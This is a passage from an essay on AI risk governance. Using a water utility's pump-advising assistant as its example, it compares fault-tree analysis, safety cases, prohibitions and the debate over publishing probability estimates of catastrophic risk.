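- The operator doesn't lower the pressure when it is too high.
- The operator lowers it too late.
- The operator stops lowering it too soon.

Finally, they look for possible causes of each of these. The gauge might read too low and mislead both the operator and the assistant, so neither would catch the other's mistake. Or the assistant might have an out-of-date record that shows a stronger pipe. Its advice would be correct for that pipe, the operator would follow the procedure, and the pump would run as instructed, but the main would still burst. A fault tree that listed only broken parts would omit this case.

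The engineers can turn each finding into a requirement. For example, the pump should reject any instruction that would take the old main above 10 bar, and the operator should have a second gauge that the assistant doesn't use. The engineers don't need probabilities to see that these are good ideas. But if the analysis produces 60 such requirements and the utility can afford only 15, someone has to choose among them, and will probably start with the failures that seem most likely or most harmful.

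#### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer or operator argues step by step, and with evidence for each step, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. The control room's safety case might be that the assistant can't burst the main, because the lock prevents excessive pressure and technicians test the lock every month. The argument replaces a single risk figure as the basis for approval, and a critic can attack any step of it.

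Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers want AI safety cases to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below an acceptable limit, which again requires an explicit probability estimate. The utility's argument gives no number, but it still depends on the lock being unlikely to break between monthly tests.

Safety cases were designed for mature technologies, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may create false confidence when the dangers are numerous or hard to model. Jackson and colleagues see safety cases as a complement to quantitative models, which can supply some of the evidence for them. This seems the right role, because a safety case can be well written and still omit a serious hazard.

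#### Prohibition

Some risks may be so bad that a government or company rules them out. Jackson and colleagues cite the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines. The EU AI Act also prohibits certain uses of AI. A ban replaces the case-by-case calculation, so nobody can argue for an exception by producing a low estimate of the risk.

Whoever writes the ban still has to judge which activities are dangerous enough to include, since almost anything could conceivably lead to a catastrophe, and consider what people will do instead. The utility could forbid the assistant to control pumps directly and lose very little, because its operators already make the decisions. If it banned the assistant altogether, the operators would go back to working without advice, and they make mistakes too.

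### Whether numbers are premature

Koessler and colleagues give reasons besides the shortage of past incidents to distrust today's estimates. Researchers don't understand well why AI models fail. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about potential attackers, so neither has all the relevant information. Ziosi and colleagues also warn of false precision.

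Collman and colleagues reply that good risk management requires a number for uncertainty, even if it starts as a guess that the company revises as it learns more. They want companies to publish these estimates so that outsiders can criticise them. They also believe that honest estimates would show continued development to be reckless, so they already expect high estimates. Developers have an incentive to produce low ones, which is a good reason to have both sides' figures in public.

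Koessler and colleagues disagree with Collman and colleagues less than it may appear, because both see problems with ignoring likelihood. Koessler and colleagues accept that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model. They worry that ignoring likelihood could make capability thresholds too strict, because a dangerous ability may never lead to harm if attackers can't get access to it. Collman and colleagues worry that it makes the frameworks too lax, because a danger nobody lists is treated as posing no risk. Without a risk estimate, it is hard to tell whether a company is being too strict or too lax.

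Collman and colleagues are right that a company still judges likelihood when it refuses to write down a number, but that doesn't mean a written number should decide whether the risk is acceptable. When estimates differ as widely as the laboratory forecasters' did, a company could pass or fail depending on which forecaster it hired.

A sensible rule would require the company to publish its full range of estimates, with reasons, and to treat them as decisive only when the whole range falls on one side of the limit. When the limit falls inside the range, the company should have to add a safeguard that works even if the higher estimates are right, or explain why those estimates are wrong. Under this rule, the utility would publish its range of once in 500 to once in 50,000 years and would probably buy the lock.
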